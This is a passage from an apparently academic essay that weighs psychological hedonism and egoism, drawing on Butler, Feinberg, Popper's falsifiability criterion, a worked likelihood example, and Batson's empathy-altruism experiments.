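Other kinds of egoism would survive even if Butler could prove that some of these desires are ultimate. If someone wants to play hockey for its own sake, and would gain nothing from it if she didn't, then hedonism is false of her. But the Stanford Encyclopedia notes that an egoist could take a person's good to consist in the satisfaction of her desires about herself, which include her desire to play hockey. To refute this egoist, a critic would need an example of someone who ultimately wants something that isn't part of her own good on any account of what her good is.

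### From "my desire" to "my own good"

Some argue that I always act for myself because all my desires are mine. The pleasure I get from fulfilling them is mine too, which seems to support the argument. Butler allowed that someone might call every desire self-love for this reason, but in that case, he wrote, "no creature whatever can possibly act but merely from self-love". We would then need new words to distinguish a man who coolly works out what will profit him from one who ruins himself for a friend or for revenge. They are alike only in that each gratifies an inclination of his own. Feinberg adds that on this usage an unselfish act would have to have no motive at all.

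Butler also argued that if the pleasure of helping a neighbour made benevolence a form of self-love, the pleasure of winning honours would make ambition one too. Yet people who suspect that benevolence is secretly selfish seldom doubt that an ambitious man wants the honours themselves. Butler saw no more reason to explain away benevolence than ambition, since both are desires for something outside the person who has them.

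The word "satisfaction" makes the mistake easy to miss. The Internet Encyclopedia quotes Bernard Williams's distinction between "desiring the satisfaction of one's desire" and "desiring one's own satisfaction". A woman may want her grandchildren to stay friends after her death. If they do, her desire is satisfied because what she wanted has happened, but she is dead and feels no satisfaction. Everyone who acts on a desire is trying to satisfy it in the first sense, but it doesn't follow that they are seeking a feeling of their own, which is what hedonists need to show.

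### Feinberg's two senses of pleasure

Feinberg thinks that "pleasure" has two meanings and that hedonism fails on both. It can mean a quality of certain sensations, such as the taste of something sweet or the warmth of a hot bath. It can also mean satisfaction, the gratified feeling that people often have when they get what they want. A person can have satisfaction without pleasant sensations, since a masochist may get it from painful ones.

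Feinberg argues that if pleasure is a kind of sensation, ordinary life contradicts psychological hedonism. When he is very hungry, he usually wants a steak and some potatoes. He has occasionally gone to an expensive French or Chinese restaurant for the taste, but he considers this an exception. Though he enjoys hot baths, he often takes one just to get clean. A few gourmets may eat only for the taste, but if hedonism were true, everyone would be a gourmet about everything. Feinberg also mentions the Christian martyrs who faced the lions, and Russian soldiers at Stalingrad who set themselves on fire and threw themselves on German tanks.

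Some of these examples are much stronger than others. A hedonist can say that Feinberg wants the steak to stop his hunger pangs and the bath to avoid feeling grubby. The martyrs may have expected bliss in heaven. The soldiers are much harder to explain, because it is hard to think of any pleasure they could have hoped for that would outweigh burning alive.

Feinberg seems right that bodily sensations cannot be all that people want, but hedonists need not claim that they are. Mill's lover of virtue takes pleasure in the consciousness of having it, which is hardly a sensation like the warmth of a bath. The more serious question is whether hedonism also fails if "pleasure" means satisfaction.

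Feinberg argues that nobody can state the theory properly. Suppose people desire only satisfaction. If we ask what is being satisfied, the answer is their desires. If we ask what those desires are for, the answer is satisfaction, and we can repeat the two questions forever without learning what anybody wants.

### Whether the regress works

The regress does defeat a hedonist who thinks satisfaction is just the fulfilment of a desire. If a man's only wish were that this same wish come true, nothing would count as granting it.

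Feinberg, however, used "satisfaction" to mean a feeling of gratification, which he distinguished from the mere fulfilment of a desire. A person can want a feeling without wanting any particular cause of it, just as a man can want to be drunk without caring what he drinks. If we ask him "satisfaction of what?", we are asking what will produce the feeling, but he has already told us that he wants the feeling itself. So the question doesn't lead to a regress for a hedonist who means a felt satisfaction.

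This hedonist still has to explain how people get the feeling. If satisfaction comes from fulfilling desires, someone who wants it must have other desires to fulfil. But those desires can be instrumental. A woman who does a crossword every morning may not care about the answer to 14 across for its own sake. She wants the satisfaction of finishing, and to get it she has to spend half an hour wanting the answers. Her aim is coherent, and a hedonist could say that the rest of life works the same way.

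The hedonist would face a problem only if he also claimed that all pleasure comes from fulfilling desires. On his theory, people desire other things because they expect pleasure from them. If those things pleased them only because they desired them, nothing would explain why people expect pleasure from food and not from stones. A man who somehow came to expect pleasure from swallowing stones would want to swallow them, and would be pleased once he had. Tilley mentions, but leaves for another paper, the suggestion that Butler's argument should be read as roughly this complaint, that hedonism poorly explains why some things please us more than others.

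The hedonist can escape Feinberg's regress by admitting that some things please us whether or not we already want them, as sugar does. His theory is then coherent and might be true. Perhaps seeing someone's relief is naturally pleasant too, and people learn to help others to get that pleasure. Heathwood (2006), in *The reduction of sensory pleasure to desire*, thinks the claim that only a desire for pleasure motivates people is most naturally read as empirical psychology, not as a conceptual truth. On that reading, evidence about what moves people could refute the claim, but the regress does not.

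The regress does not refute Mill either. When asked what satisfies people, he can answer music, money or virtue, and the questions stop there. On Skorupski's interpretation, the regress cannot begin, because people want virtue itself rather than the satisfaction of having it. But on that interpretation Mill is no longer a psychological hedonist.

### The paradox of hedonism

Philosophers have long observed that people who aim only at their own happiness tend not to find it. Butler compared self-love to a parent's excessive fondness for a child, which does the child no good. Feinberg imagines a man, Jones, who has no curiosity and is bored by mountains, novels, music, sport and conversation. Other people's misery does not trouble him. His only desire is to be happy, and Feinberg expects him to be wretched. Some people are happy, so Feinberg concludes that they must have strong desires for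 things other than their own happiness.

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sober and Wilson reply that this would at most be an objection to *advising* people to care only about themselves. Psychological hedonism only describes what people ultimately want, and people can want something in a way that stops them from getting it. For example, an insomniac is still trying to fall asleep even if the effort keeps him awake.

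Feinberg's argument from happy people has the same gap as Butler's. Happy people do want things besides happiness, but they might want those things only as means to it. Jones is unusual because he lacks even instrumental interests. If he read Feinberg, he might take up gardening in the hope that it would make him happy, and hedonism could explain that choice. But if Feinberg is right that gardening makes people happy only when they care about it for its own sake, Jones's plan can succeed only if he comes to care about gardening that way, which would make hedonism false of him.

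## What makes a one-goal theory testable

None of the arguments so far refutes psychological hedonism, so we need evidence about what people ultimately want to judge whether it is true. Many critics say that no evidence could count against it. They may mean that the theory is true by definition, that its defenders explain away every contrary result, or only that it is hard to test in practice. People often confuse these complaints, but they have different consequences. If the theory is true by definition, we learn nothing about human motives from it. If its defenders explain away every contrary result, they might never find out if it were false. If it is only hard to test, there may be nothing wrong with it.

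### Two soldiers and a grenade

Most people would call a soldier unselfish if he throws himself on a grenade to save the men around him, and selfish if he pushes a comrade onto it to save himself.

An egoist might answer that the man who jumped did what he most wanted, and so pursued his own interest. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this is true if a person's interest is the satisfaction of all his preferences, whatever they are for, because then everyone who acts intentionally acts in his own interest. But the man who pushed his comrade also did what he most wanted, so the two soldiers are equally selfish under this version of egoism.

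A more careful egoist could also say that both soldiers acted from self-interest. Perhaps the man who jumped believed that letting the others die would bring him years of guilt, and preferred death. Unlike the first egoist's explanation, this is a factual claim that could turn out to be wrong. It would be false if he would have jumped even when he expected to forget the whole thing by evening. The Stanford Encyclopedia says there is no reason to think that such an explanation covers every case, and adds that his guilt may presuppose a desire to do right that was not about himself.

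Feinberg thought that the trivial version changes the meaning of "selfish". *Hauptli's Supplement on Feinberg's "Psychological Egoism"* summarises his argument that we understand a word like "large" or "selfish" only if we also understand its opposite. An egoist who counts every possible act as selfish therefore seems to be using "selfish" to mean just "motivated".

A series of definitions that each look harmless can have the same effect. Thomas Hobbes wrote in 1651 that the object of every man's voluntary acts is "some good to himself". The philosopher Bernard Gert called this "tautological egoism", in an analysis reported by Fieser (2001) in *Egoism vs. Altruism*. Hobbes defines a voluntary act as one that proceeds from the will, and the will as the last appetite a person has in deliberating. He also says that each man calls good whatever he desires. With these definitions, Hobbes's sentence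 means only that people who act voluntarily seek something they desire, which is true of both soldiers.

Fieser replies that Hobbes also gave empirical arguments, including one from how often people expect something in return for a favour. This is a fair defence of Hobbes, but it does not defend the sentence Gert analysed, which is a tautology and needs no support from observations. If the observations about favours support anything, they support a stronger claim about what people desire, which exceptions could refute.

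Mill replies that anything people want for its own sake, such as virtue, is part of their happiness. On the wide reading, where "happiness" covers whatever people want for its own sake, this is true by definition. On the narrow reading, where "happiness" means pleasure, it could be false, because it requires that whatever people want for its own sake also pleases them.

### Macaulay on James Mill

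The historian Thomas Babington Macaulay made the same complaint in 1829 against John Stuart Mill's father, James Mill. In an essay on government, James Mill had tried to deduce how rulers behave from the principle that people pursue their own interest. He concluded that rulers will plunder their subjects unless something checks them, and recommended frequent elections. Liberty Fund's *Mill-Macaulay Debate on Government*, a reading list on the dispute, describes James Mill's theory as a worst-case model in which a government is like a slave-driver.

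Macaulay granted that men always act from self-interest, but only in the sense that they do as they choose if they can. He wrote that one man goes without his dinner to add a shilling to a hundred thousand pounds, while another runs into debt to give balls. A third cuts his father's throat to get his old clothes, and a fourth risks his life to save an enemy. All four acted from self-interest in this sense, so we learn nothing about them from being told that they did.

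Macaulay also noticed that we can tell from a man's actions what he thought his interest was, but we cannot predict his actions with certainty from what we take his interest to be. James Mill had to reason in the second way, because he wanted to predict what kings and parliaments would do.

To show how little the principle settles, Macaulay used it to argue for the opposite of Mill's conclusion. Rulers avoid whatever gives them pain. It pains them when the people think badly of them, and the people think badly of rulers who hurt them. Therefore, no ruler will ever hurt the people. Macaulay did not believe this. He thought Mill had reached his own conclusion by using words in two senses. When Mill stated the principle, the objects of a man's desire could be anything he wanted, and nobody could deny that people pursue them. But he applied it as if people wanted only what they could get by plunder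 and oppression, and in that sense the principle was false.

The dispute also offers a good example of a theorist rescuing a claim from awkward evidence. James Mill had admitted that the Danes were as well governed under their absolute monarch as any people in Europe, and Macaulay used this against him. A defender of Mill, whom Macaulay took to be Bentham, replied in the *Westminster Review* that the King of Denmark was not really a despot, since the people would turn against him if he behaved badly.

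This answer depends on whether the Danes would have risen against a bad king, so it is not true by definition, and someone could have looked for evidence. But the defender gave it only after Denmark had become a problem for the theory. If he was ready to say the same about every country with a good absolute monarch, no such country could count against the theory.

### Popper's two men

The philosopher Karl Popper thought some well-known theories of human behaviour could absorb any result in this way. Popper (1957), in *Science*, recalls telling the psychologist Alfred Adler in 1919 about a child who did not seem to fit Adler's theory of inferiority feelings. Adler easily explained the case, although he had never seen the child. When Popper asked how he could be so sure, Adler cited his "thousandfold experience". Popper replied that Adler would presumably now add this case to that experience.

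Popper then imagines one man who pushes a child into the water to drown it, and another who gives his life trying to save the child. A follower of Freud can say that the murderer suffers from repression and that the rescuer has achieved sublimation, the redirection of an impulse into something admirable. A follower of Adler can say that both men feel inferior, and that the murderer needed to prove to himself that he dared to commit a crime, while the rescuer needed to prove that he dared to attempt a rescue. Popper could not think of any human behaviour that either theory would fail to fit. Admirers of Freud and Adler thought this was the best argument for the theories, but Popper came to think it was their weakness.

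Neither explanation is true by definition, since a man might drown a child without feeling inferior to anyone. But the theorist chooses the explanation after learning what the man did. Lincoln's account of the pigs has the same weakness, because if he had stayed in the coach, he could have said that he wanted a quiet afternoon and clean trousers.

Popper contrasted these theories with Einstein's theory of gravitation. According to Einstein, the sun's gravity bends starlight, so stars that appear close to the sun should appear slightly farther from it than usual. The astronomer Arthur Eddington's expedition confirmed this during an eclipse in 1919. If there had clearly been no shift, the theory would have been wrong. Popper adds in a footnote that older physics, combined with one theory of light, could account for about half of the shift, so its size mattered too. He concluded that a confirmation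 should count only if it comes from a risky prediction like this one. He also concluded that a theory is scientific only if it could conflict with some possible observation, a criterion he called falsifiability.

Popper thought that some untestable theories had started out testable. In his view, Marx's predictions about the coming revolution were testable and turned out to be false, but Marx's followers reinterpreted both the theory and the evidence to make the two agree. Popper says a theory can always be rescued this way, but doing so destroys or lowers its scientific status.

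Popper wanted people to agree beforehand on which observations would refute a theory. He asked what a patient could do to convince an analyst that psychoanalysis itself, and not just one diagnosis, was wrong. We can likewise ask a hedonist what would show that hedonism itself is wrong. He may admit that Lincoln did not want peace of mind, but keep his theory by suggesting that Lincoln wanted to impress his companion.

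### Feinberg's demand and the replies to it

Feinberg wrote that until we know what psychological egoists would count as unselfish behaviour, we cannot very well know what they mean when they say that all voluntary behaviour is selfish. Fieser gives the example of an Aunt Emma who gives her last cent to a beggar and goes hungry. The egoist finds a selfish motive for her act, as Lincoln did for his own, and would find one for any saint or martyr. Feinberg suspected that egoists would let no conceivable behaviour count as evidence against their claim. In that case, he argued, the claim can be true only because of how they define "selfish".

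This last step does not follow. Suppose a man insists that his horse is the fastest in the county and has an excuse for every race it loses. He is still making a factual claim about the horse, probably a false one, and his excuses do not make it true by definition. Similarly, an egoist might hold a factual theory of motivation and stubbornly refuse to give it up.

Feinberg's demand helps us tell whether an egoist is being stubborn or has changed the meaning of his words. Fieser suggests asking him whether there is any situation, even a theoretical one, in which he would concede that someone acted entirely for another person's sake. If he cannot describe one, he has probably redefined "selfish". If he can, he is claiming that such situations never arise, and he needs evidence for that.

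The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes several objections to the complaint that egoism is unfalsifiable, including that an untestable theory might still be true. Popper agreed. He thought that much of what Freud and Adler said was important, and that nearly all scientific theories had grown out of myths. He meant his falsifiability criterion to separate science from everything else, not truth from falsehood. So if psychological hedonism were untestable, we would have no scientific evidence for it, but people might still ultimately want only pleasure.

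Sober and Wilson pointed out that egoism's opponents face the same difficulty. These opponents hold that people have both egoistic and altruistic ultimate desires, so they can explain either soldier after the event by saying that concern for others moved the man who jumped and concern for himself moved the man who pushed. In one respect their view is harder to refute than egoism, because it implies only that *some* ultimate desires are altruistic. Even if psychologists showed that five hundred helpers in a row wanted only peace of mind, its defenders could reply that the next one might be altruistic.

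The encyclopedia's most important reply is that egoists have told us that a single non-egoistic ultimate desire would refute their theory. Likewise, a single non-hedonistic ultimate desire would refute hedonism, so it is not true by definition either. But Popper asked for a possible observation, and an ultimate desire is not an observation. To meet his standard, each theory also needs a claim that connects ultimate desires with what people do or report.

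Fieser proposes testing egoism by introspection. If Aunt Emma examined her motives sincerely and impartially and found no hope of benefit to herself, and enough other people did the same, this would count against egoism. It would do so even if an unconscious process in their brains aimed at their own benefit, because the theory would concern only conscious motives. Limiting egoism in this way makes it testable but also weaker. Aunt Emma's finding would not count against a hedonist who believes in hidden motives, because that hedonist already expects her to find none.

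### Difficulty in practice

Feinberg observed that psychologists tend to avoid generalisations about motives as sweeping and vague as this one. Its vagueness is a fault, but the theory is also hard to test because some motives are hard to isolate in an experiment. An experimenter who suspects that people are helping for money can stop paying them. Sober and Wilson noted that internal rewards, such as a good conscience, are much harder to take away.

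Einstein's prediction was hard to check too, because the sun's glare normally hides the stars around it and astronomers had to wait for an eclipse. But his theory was just as testable before the eclipse. Psychologists have likewise found indirect ways to separate helping from the good feelings it brings. Sober and Wilson claimed that new egoistic explanations could account for the results of these experiments. Daniel Batson, who ran many of them, replied in *Unto Others: A Service... and a Disservice* (2000) that the evidence had already ruled those explanations out.

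### Testing a theory together with its assumptions

Suppose as Lincoln is about to climb down from the coach, someone offers him a harmless pill that guarantees peace of mind about the pigs. If peace of mind is all he wants, it seems he should take the pill and drive on.

The theory yields this prediction only if we add auxiliary assumptions. We must assume that Lincoln understands the offer, believes the pill will work, and is not afraid that it will make him ill. We must also assume that taking the pill is not too unpleasant in itself. In the moment before it took effect, the thought of abandoning the pigs might horrify him so much that he would rather get muddy.

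If Lincoln refuses the pill, we know that either the theory or one of the assumptions is false, but not which. A single observation can hardly ever refute a theory by itself, which is one reason philosophers dispute falsifiability as a criterion. The same problem arises in physics. Popper conceded that the instruments of 1919 did not allow complete assurance about the results, and an astronomer who had found no shift in the stars could have suspected a fault in his telescope before doubting Einstein's theory.

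So a hedonist who blames an assumption may be right, but we need a separate way to check that assumption. If he says that Lincoln distrusted the pill, we can see whether Lincoln takes it to stop worrying about a lawsuit. If he says that Lincoln could not face the moment of abandoning the pigs, we can give the pill to another traveller at breakfast, before he sees any pigs. If that traveller later wades calmly into the slough, he cannot be doing it to escape that moment. The Stanford Encyclopedia makes a similar point about experiments on helping. An egoist may say the subjects believed that only helping would relieve their distress, but psychologists can test separately whether they believed this.

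A theory is testable if, given fixed background assumptions, it makes some possible observations less likely than others. This standard is weaker than Popper's, that a good theory forbids certain things to happen. The weaker standard suits theories of motivation better, because people are sometimes confused or in a hurry, and few choices are strictly impossible.

### Ten people and a pill

In an invented experiment, ten people, one at a time, come across pigs in a slough. Each can either rescue the pigs or take the pill and walk on. Eight rescue the pigs and two take the pill.

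We can compare three theories of what these people want, as long as we set the probabilities before anyone chooses. If they care about the pigs, each refuses the pill with probability 0.9. If they want only peace of mind, each refuses with probability 0.1, which allows for a few who distrust the pill or misunderstand the offer. The third theory is that people want "satisfaction", which its defender can find in either choice. This theory doesn't imply a probability of refusal, but we can assign 0.5 because its defender has no more reason to expect one choice than the other.

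The likelihood of a theory is how probable our observations would be if the theory were true. If the ten people choose independently, we get it by multiplying the probabilities of their choices under the theory.

| Theory | Probability of refusing | Calculation | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concern for the pigs | 0.9 | 0.9⁸ × 0.1² | about 0.0043 |
| Peace of mind | 0.1 | 0.1⁸ × 0.9² | 0.0000000081 |
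| Satisfaction either way | 0.5 | 0.5¹⁰ | about 0.00098 |

All three numbers are small because any particular sequence of ten choices is unlikely, so we should look at the ratios between them. The result favours concern for the pigs over peace of mind by more than 500,000 to 1, but over the theory that fits either choice by only about 4.4 to 1. The experiment doesn't rule out the theory that fits either choice, which does far better than peace of mind, a bold theory that was wrong. But it does worse than concern for the pigs, which was equally bold and made the right prediction.

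The person who bet on concern for the pigs could easily have done worse. If seven people had refused instead of eight, the likelihood of her theory would have been about 0.00048, about half that of the accommodating theory. The defender of "satisfaction" doesn't face this risk, because the likelihood of his accommodating theory is 0.00098 whatever the ten people do.

The odds that people care about pigs depend on how plausible the theories were to begin with, as well as on the 4.4 to 1 ratio. Someone who first thought the accommodating theory ten times as plausible should still prefer it afterwards, by about 2.3 to 1. If another ten people then chose in the same proportion, the combined ratio would be about 19 to 1, and he should change his mind.

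The result also depends heavily on the auxiliary assumptions. Suppose many people distrust pills, so that even those who want only peace of mind refuse with a probability of 0.6. The likelihood of the peace-of-mind theory then rises to about 0.0027, and the likelihood ratio in favor of concern for the pigs is only 1.6 to 1. A hedonist who suspects widespread distrust therefore has a serious objection to the experiment, but he needs separate evidence of it, because otherwise he could pick whatever figure made his theory fit the results.

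### Why fitting a result afterwards earns no credit

The defender of "satisfaction" may object that his likelihood should be 1, not 0.5. After the experiment, he can explain why each of the eight refused and each of the two accepted, and he says the result was certain given those explanations.

But he would have explained any other result just as well. Ten people with two options each can produce 1,024 sequences of choices. The probabilities of these sequences have to add up to 1, so he cannot give every sequence a probability of 1. If he had no reason beforehand to expect one sequence more than another, he has to give each a probability of 1/1,024, the same 0.00098 as before.

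A theorist can also get this unearned advantage by adjusting a number. Suppose someone looks at the eight refusals and announces that people refuse such pills with a probability of 0.8. The likelihood of his theory is about 0.0067, which is better than 0.0043. But if three people had refused, he would have announced 0.3. To compare him fairly with someone who committed herself to 0.9 in advance, we have to average over all the numbers he was prepared to announce. If he was equally ready to announce any number *p* between 0 and 1, the average is

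∫₀¹ *p*⁸(1 − *p*)² d*p* = 1/495,

or about 0.0020, which is less than half the likelihood of the theory he claimed to beat. His figure of 0.8 may still be correct, and he can earn credit for it by predicting what the next ten people will do.

Adler's thousand cases have the same problem. If he would have counted each case as support for his theory whatever the patient had done, another case was no evidence for it. As Popper put it, such cases confirm only that one can interpret them in the light of the theory.

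Old evidence can still support a theory. Suppose the experiment had taken place years ago, and someone who had never heard of it arrived at the figure of 0.9 from other facts about people and animals. The eight refusals would support her theory as much as if she had predicted them, because she could not have adjusted it to fit them. Old evidence can support hedonism in the same way if the hedonist says, without looking at the result, which pleasure people are after and what they would give up to get it.

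## Experiments that set pleasure against other human goals

The social psychologist Daniel Batson spent decades testing egoist explanations of why people help others. He and his colleagues replaced "self-interest" with a specific aim, such as avoiding blame, and looked for a situation in which someone with that aim would act differently from someone who cared about the person in need.

Batson and Shaw (1991), in *Evidence for Altruism*, illustrate the method with an office romance. Suzie, who loves music, is unusually attentive one morning to Frank, who is homely but rich. Frank can't tell whether she likes him or wants him to take her to a concert. At lunch Suzie finds that her father has sent her two tickets. If she then walks coolly past Frank to invite John, Frank can conclude that she was after the concert.

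In the morning, Suzie's flirting fitted both an interest in Frank and a wish to go to the concert. In-Mind's *Altruism* compares this to having one equation with two unknowns. The tickets then let her go to the concert without Frank. If she had kept flirting with him after lunch, he could have ruled out the concert as her aim, but she might still have been after his money. The method rules out aims one at a time, so it can only rule out aims that somebody has thought of.

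### Empathy and helping

Batson's tests concern what he calls empathy, a feeling of sympathy, compassion or tenderness towards someone in need. He distinguishes it from personal distress, which is feeling upset or anxious oneself. His "empathy-altruism hypothesis" is that empathy produces an ultimate desire to help the other person.

Psychologists produce empathy in the laboratory mainly by asking people to imagine how someone in trouble feels or by making that person seem similar to them. Many studies have found that people who feel more empathy help more. Most of these studies were small, so later failures to reproduce well-known results in psychology gave reason to worry about them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism* reports a larger 2018 study in which McAuliffe and colleagues registered their plan in advance, tested 680 people online, and found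 clear support for the link between empathy and helping.

An egoist can accept this link between empathy and helping. People might help because empathy hurts and they want the hurt to stop. They might also have learned that others will blame them more for ignoring someone they feel sorry for, or that they will blame themselves. McAuliffe's result supports the link, but it does not help us choose between explanations of it.

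### Elaine and the electric shocks

In an experiment that Batson and his colleagues published in 1981, students watched a recording of Elaine, who appeared to receive electric shocks at random intervals while she tried to do a task. They thought she was another student and that they were seeing her live on closed-circuit television, but she was working for the experimenters. After the second trial, Elaine said that a childhood trauma had made her unusually sensitive to shocks. The assistant in the recording wondered aloud whether the observer might take her place, and the experimenter then asked the student who was watching.

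The experimenters told some students that if they refused, they would have to watch eight more trials, and told others that they could leave. They also gave each student a questionnaire about values and interests that Elaine had supposedly filled in. Half the students saw answers that closely matched their own, which the experimenters had collected weeks before, and the other half saw very different answers. The similarity was meant to produce empathy.

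If people help only to end their own discomfort, they should help less when they can leave, however much empathy they feel. If empathy makes them want Elaine to be spared, leaving won't achieve what they want, because she would still be getting the shocks. Both theories are compatible with people who feel little empathy helping mainly when they would otherwise have to keep watching her.

| | Low empathy, free to go | Low empathy, must watch | High empathy, free to go | High empathy, must watch |
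|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helping to end one's own discomfort | Low | High | Low | High |
| Empathy produces concern for Elaine | Low | High | High | High |

The two theories differ only in what they predict for people who feel strong empathy and are free to leave. Most students in this group offered to take the shocks, as Batson had predicted. Helping was low only among students who felt little empathy and could leave. Batson and his colleagues ran six experiments of this kind, varying the sufferer and how they made it easy to leave, and usually found the same pattern.

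The exception was a study in which the experimenters told students that the shocks would be "clearly painful but not harmful", the highest of four levels. Even students who reported a good deal of empathy tended to leave if they could. Batson argues that their concern was real but weaker than their fear of pain. The experimenters had expected this result and designed the study to produce it, so his explanation is not the kind of after-the-fact excuse that critics accuse egoists of making.

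### Whether leaving would end the distress

A hedonist can object that students may keep thinking about Elaine after they leave the room. Those who felt little for her might expect to forget her soon, while those who felt a lot might expect to worry all evening. If so, taking the shocks would be the second group's only way to get peace of mind, and they would help for the reason Lincoln gave. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the objection with the question of whether you would expect to stop worrying about your mother if you left her in grave distress.

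If this objection is right about what students expected, both theories predict the same results in all four conditions, so Batson's results cannot distinguish between them. Stocks and colleagues tested the objection in 2009 by varying how easy people thought it would be to stop thinking about the sufferer. Empathy was still associated with helping when people expected this to be fairly easy, so the wish to escape a memory does not seem to explain why they helped.

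The mother is a harder case, because evidence of how students treat strangers doesn't rule out that some people help a parent to relieve their own worry. But for hedonism to be true, that motive or some other desire for pleasure must also explain how the students treat strangers.

### Fear of what others will think

Perhaps people who feel empathy help because they expect others to think badly of them if they don't. Fultz, Batson and colleagues tested this in 1986 with female undergraduates. In one of their two studies, each student read notes from Janet Arnold, a lonely first-year student from another state who was hoping to find a friend. The experimenters asked some students to imagine how Janet felt, and others to stay objective and pay attention to how she got her message across. Each student then unexpectedly received a letter inviting her to join a study of long-term relationships,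 which would mean meeting Janet. The experimenters measured helping by how much time the student offered to spend with Janet in the next month.

Some readers believed that nobody would know if they refused. The notes came in a sealed envelope for them alone, and they sent their sealed answer to a professor who, as far as they knew, had never heard of Janet's loneliness. The letter promised that Janet would not learn of the invitation unless they accepted it. The experimenters led the other readers to expect that both Janet and the experimenter would know if they refused.

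Readers with high empathy offered more help than readers with low empathy even when they could refuse in secret. If fear of disapproval explained this difference, secrecy should have removed it. A second study, which measured empathy instead of producing it, gave a similar result.

### Guilt

Sealed envelopes don't stop people from feeling guilty when they refuse to help, and Lincoln had explained his own helping by his conscience. Batson and his colleagues could not remove guilt directly, so in three experiments published in 1988 they gave people excuses for not helping. They assumed that people blame themselves less when they have a good excuse, so someone who helps only to avoid guilt should help less when given one.

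In one experiment, people read about a young woman in need and received a form for pledging some of their time. Some forms showed that five of seven other people had pledged. The rest showed that only two had, which made it easier to refuse. People with little empathy pledged less often when they saw only two pledges, but people with high empathy did not.

In another experiment, people could divide their effort between two tasks. Each correct answer on one task earned them a raffle ticket for a $30 prize, and each correct answer on the other spared a fellow student one electric shock. The experimenters gave some people an excuse for choosing the raffle. They said that one task used numbers and the other letters, and that most people preferred the kind used in the raffle task. Someone could then work for the prize and tell themselves that they just liked numbers. Again, the excuse did not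 reduce helping among people who felt high empathy.

In the remaining experiment, people could volunteer to take shocks in place of another student, but only if they first passed a test. The experimenters told some people that most students pass it and others that most fail. If the test is hard, someone who wants only a clear conscience can volunteer and then not try, which Batson and Shaw call taking a dive. People with little empathy did worse when they thought the test was hard, as we would expect if some of them were taking a dive, whereas people with high empathy did better when they thought it was hard.

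This result is better evidence than the other two, which depend on finding no drop in helping, because a small experiment can easily miss a small drop. Here the two groups moved in opposite directions, which is hard to explain by a lack of participants. A hedonist who replies that people with high empathy would feel guilty unless they had really tried would need separate evidence that the excuse, which was designed to relieve this guilt, failed for them while it worked for everyone else.

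### The pleasure of having helped

Some people may help because they look forward to feeling good about themselves. They get this pleasure only if they do the helping, so they should be disappointed to find that somebody else has already helped. Someone who cares about the person in need should be just as glad whoever helps.

Batson and his colleagues told people that they would be able to save someone from electric shocks without giving anything up themselves. Half of them later learned that, by chance, they would not get to help. Some people in each group also learned that the threat of shocks had gone away by itself. Among people with high empathy, mood improved more when the other person was safe, whether or not they had helped. We would expect this if they cared about the other person, but it is hard to explain if they mainly wanted to feel proud of helping.

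The researchers also tried to find out what people were thinking about while they decided whether to help. Participants heard about a young woman who had lost her parents in a car accident and was struggling to keep her younger brother and sister. They then named the colours in which words were printed. People are slower to name the colour of a word when it relates to something on their minds. Among participants with high empathy, those who helped tended to be slower on words about the woman's trouble, such as LOSS and ADOPT, but not on words like PROUD, PRAISE or GUILT. This is only indirect evidence, since a person can want praise without having the word in mind at that moment.

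May (2011), in *Relational Desires and Empirical Evidence against Psychological Egoism*, describes a case that complicates the mood experiment. Nate sees a car flip over and runs to free Brenda, who is trapped underneath. His ultimate desire is that *he* help her, not merely that someone does, so he might be disappointed if another driver reached her first. But May argues that his desire is still altruistic, because it can be satisfied without benefiting Nate but not without benefiting Brenda. So even if Batson's participants had been disappointed, egoists would still have had to show that the participants wanted the pride of helping and did not simply have a desire like Nate's.

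### Sharing in the other person's relief

The mood experiment doesn't rule out a different pleasure as the motive for helping. Smith, Keating and Stotland suggested in 1989 that people with empathy help in order to share the joy of the person whose trouble is over. People would feel this joy just as much if somebody else had helped, so it is consistent with the improved moods.

Researchers tested the idea that people who feel empathy help for the joy of seeing relief. They told some people that they would find out how their help had turned out, and told others that they would not. Someone who helps for that joy has no reason to help if she will never see the relief. Empathy increased helping in both groups, but a check suggested that the attempt to vary empathy had failed, so the researchers set this result aside. They instead divided people by how much more empathy than distress they reported.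 In this analysis, empathy had no effect on helping when people expected no news, as the researchers' theory predicted. Batson and Shaw doubt that this measure was valid and conclude that the idea needed more testing.

*Empathic joy and the empathy-altruism hypothesis* (1991) describes three further experiments by Batson and colleagues. In two of them, people heard about someone in need and then chose between an update on her and, as Batson and Shaw describe it, an interview with somebody else. Before choosing, they were told that supposed experts gave her a 20, 50 or 80 per cent chance of being much better by the time of the update. If people with high empathy were seeking shared joy, they should have chosen the update more often as the odds improved, but they showed no such trend. They wanted to hear about her more than other people did, even when the news was likely to be bad.

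These experiments test the explanation indirectly, since choosing to hear news about someone isn't the same as helping them. They still count against it, because someone who wants only to enjoy another person's recovery has little reason to ask for news about a patient who will probably be no better.

### Cheering oneself up

The experiment closest to offering Lincoln a pill tested the psychologist Robert Cialdini's theory that feeling sorry for someone makes people sad, and that they help because helping cheers them up. If so, people who expect something else to cheer them up should have less reason to help.

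Schaller and Cialdini led some people to expect a pleasant experience whether or not they helped, and in 1988 they claimed support for the theory, though they admitted that the evidence was weak. The amount of help people offered fitted the theory better than Batson's, but the difference was statistically reliable only in an analysis they devised afterwards that accounted for the time of semester. The proportion of people who helped fitted Batson's theory at least as well. Batson and his colleagues then ran two similar experiments, one with electric shocks and one with the orphaned family. In both, people with high empathy still helped when they expected to cheer up anyway.

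Batson and Shaw conclude that Cialdini's explanation is "probably wrong", but add that they may be the ones who are wrong. This seems a fair summary, since each side's experiments favoured its own theory, although only Cialdini's side needed to take account of the time of semester.

### Whether helpers see themselves in the other person

Cialdini also raised the more radical objection that empathy may blur the boundary between oneself and the other person, so that people who help someone they empathize with are, in their own minds, helping themselves. In that case, Batson's experiments might have ruled out every ordinary selfish reward and still have found no altruism.

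In 1997 Cialdini and colleagues asked people to choose, from seven pairs of increasingly overlapping circles, the pair that best showed their relationship with the person they might help. They also asked how much people would use the word "we" to describe the two of them. In three studies, the "oneness" measured this way seemed to explain helping, and empathy itself seemed to make no difference.

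The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that the tests do not measure the right thing. If Sophia saves money for her old age, she is being prudent, not altruistic, because she will be the one who spends it. Helping would be egoistic in this way only if the helper believed that she and the person in need were literally the same person. Someone who picks two overlapping circles is more likely to mean that she feels close to her friend. May points out that if she really believed she existed in two bodies at once, we would naturally conclude that she was delusional.

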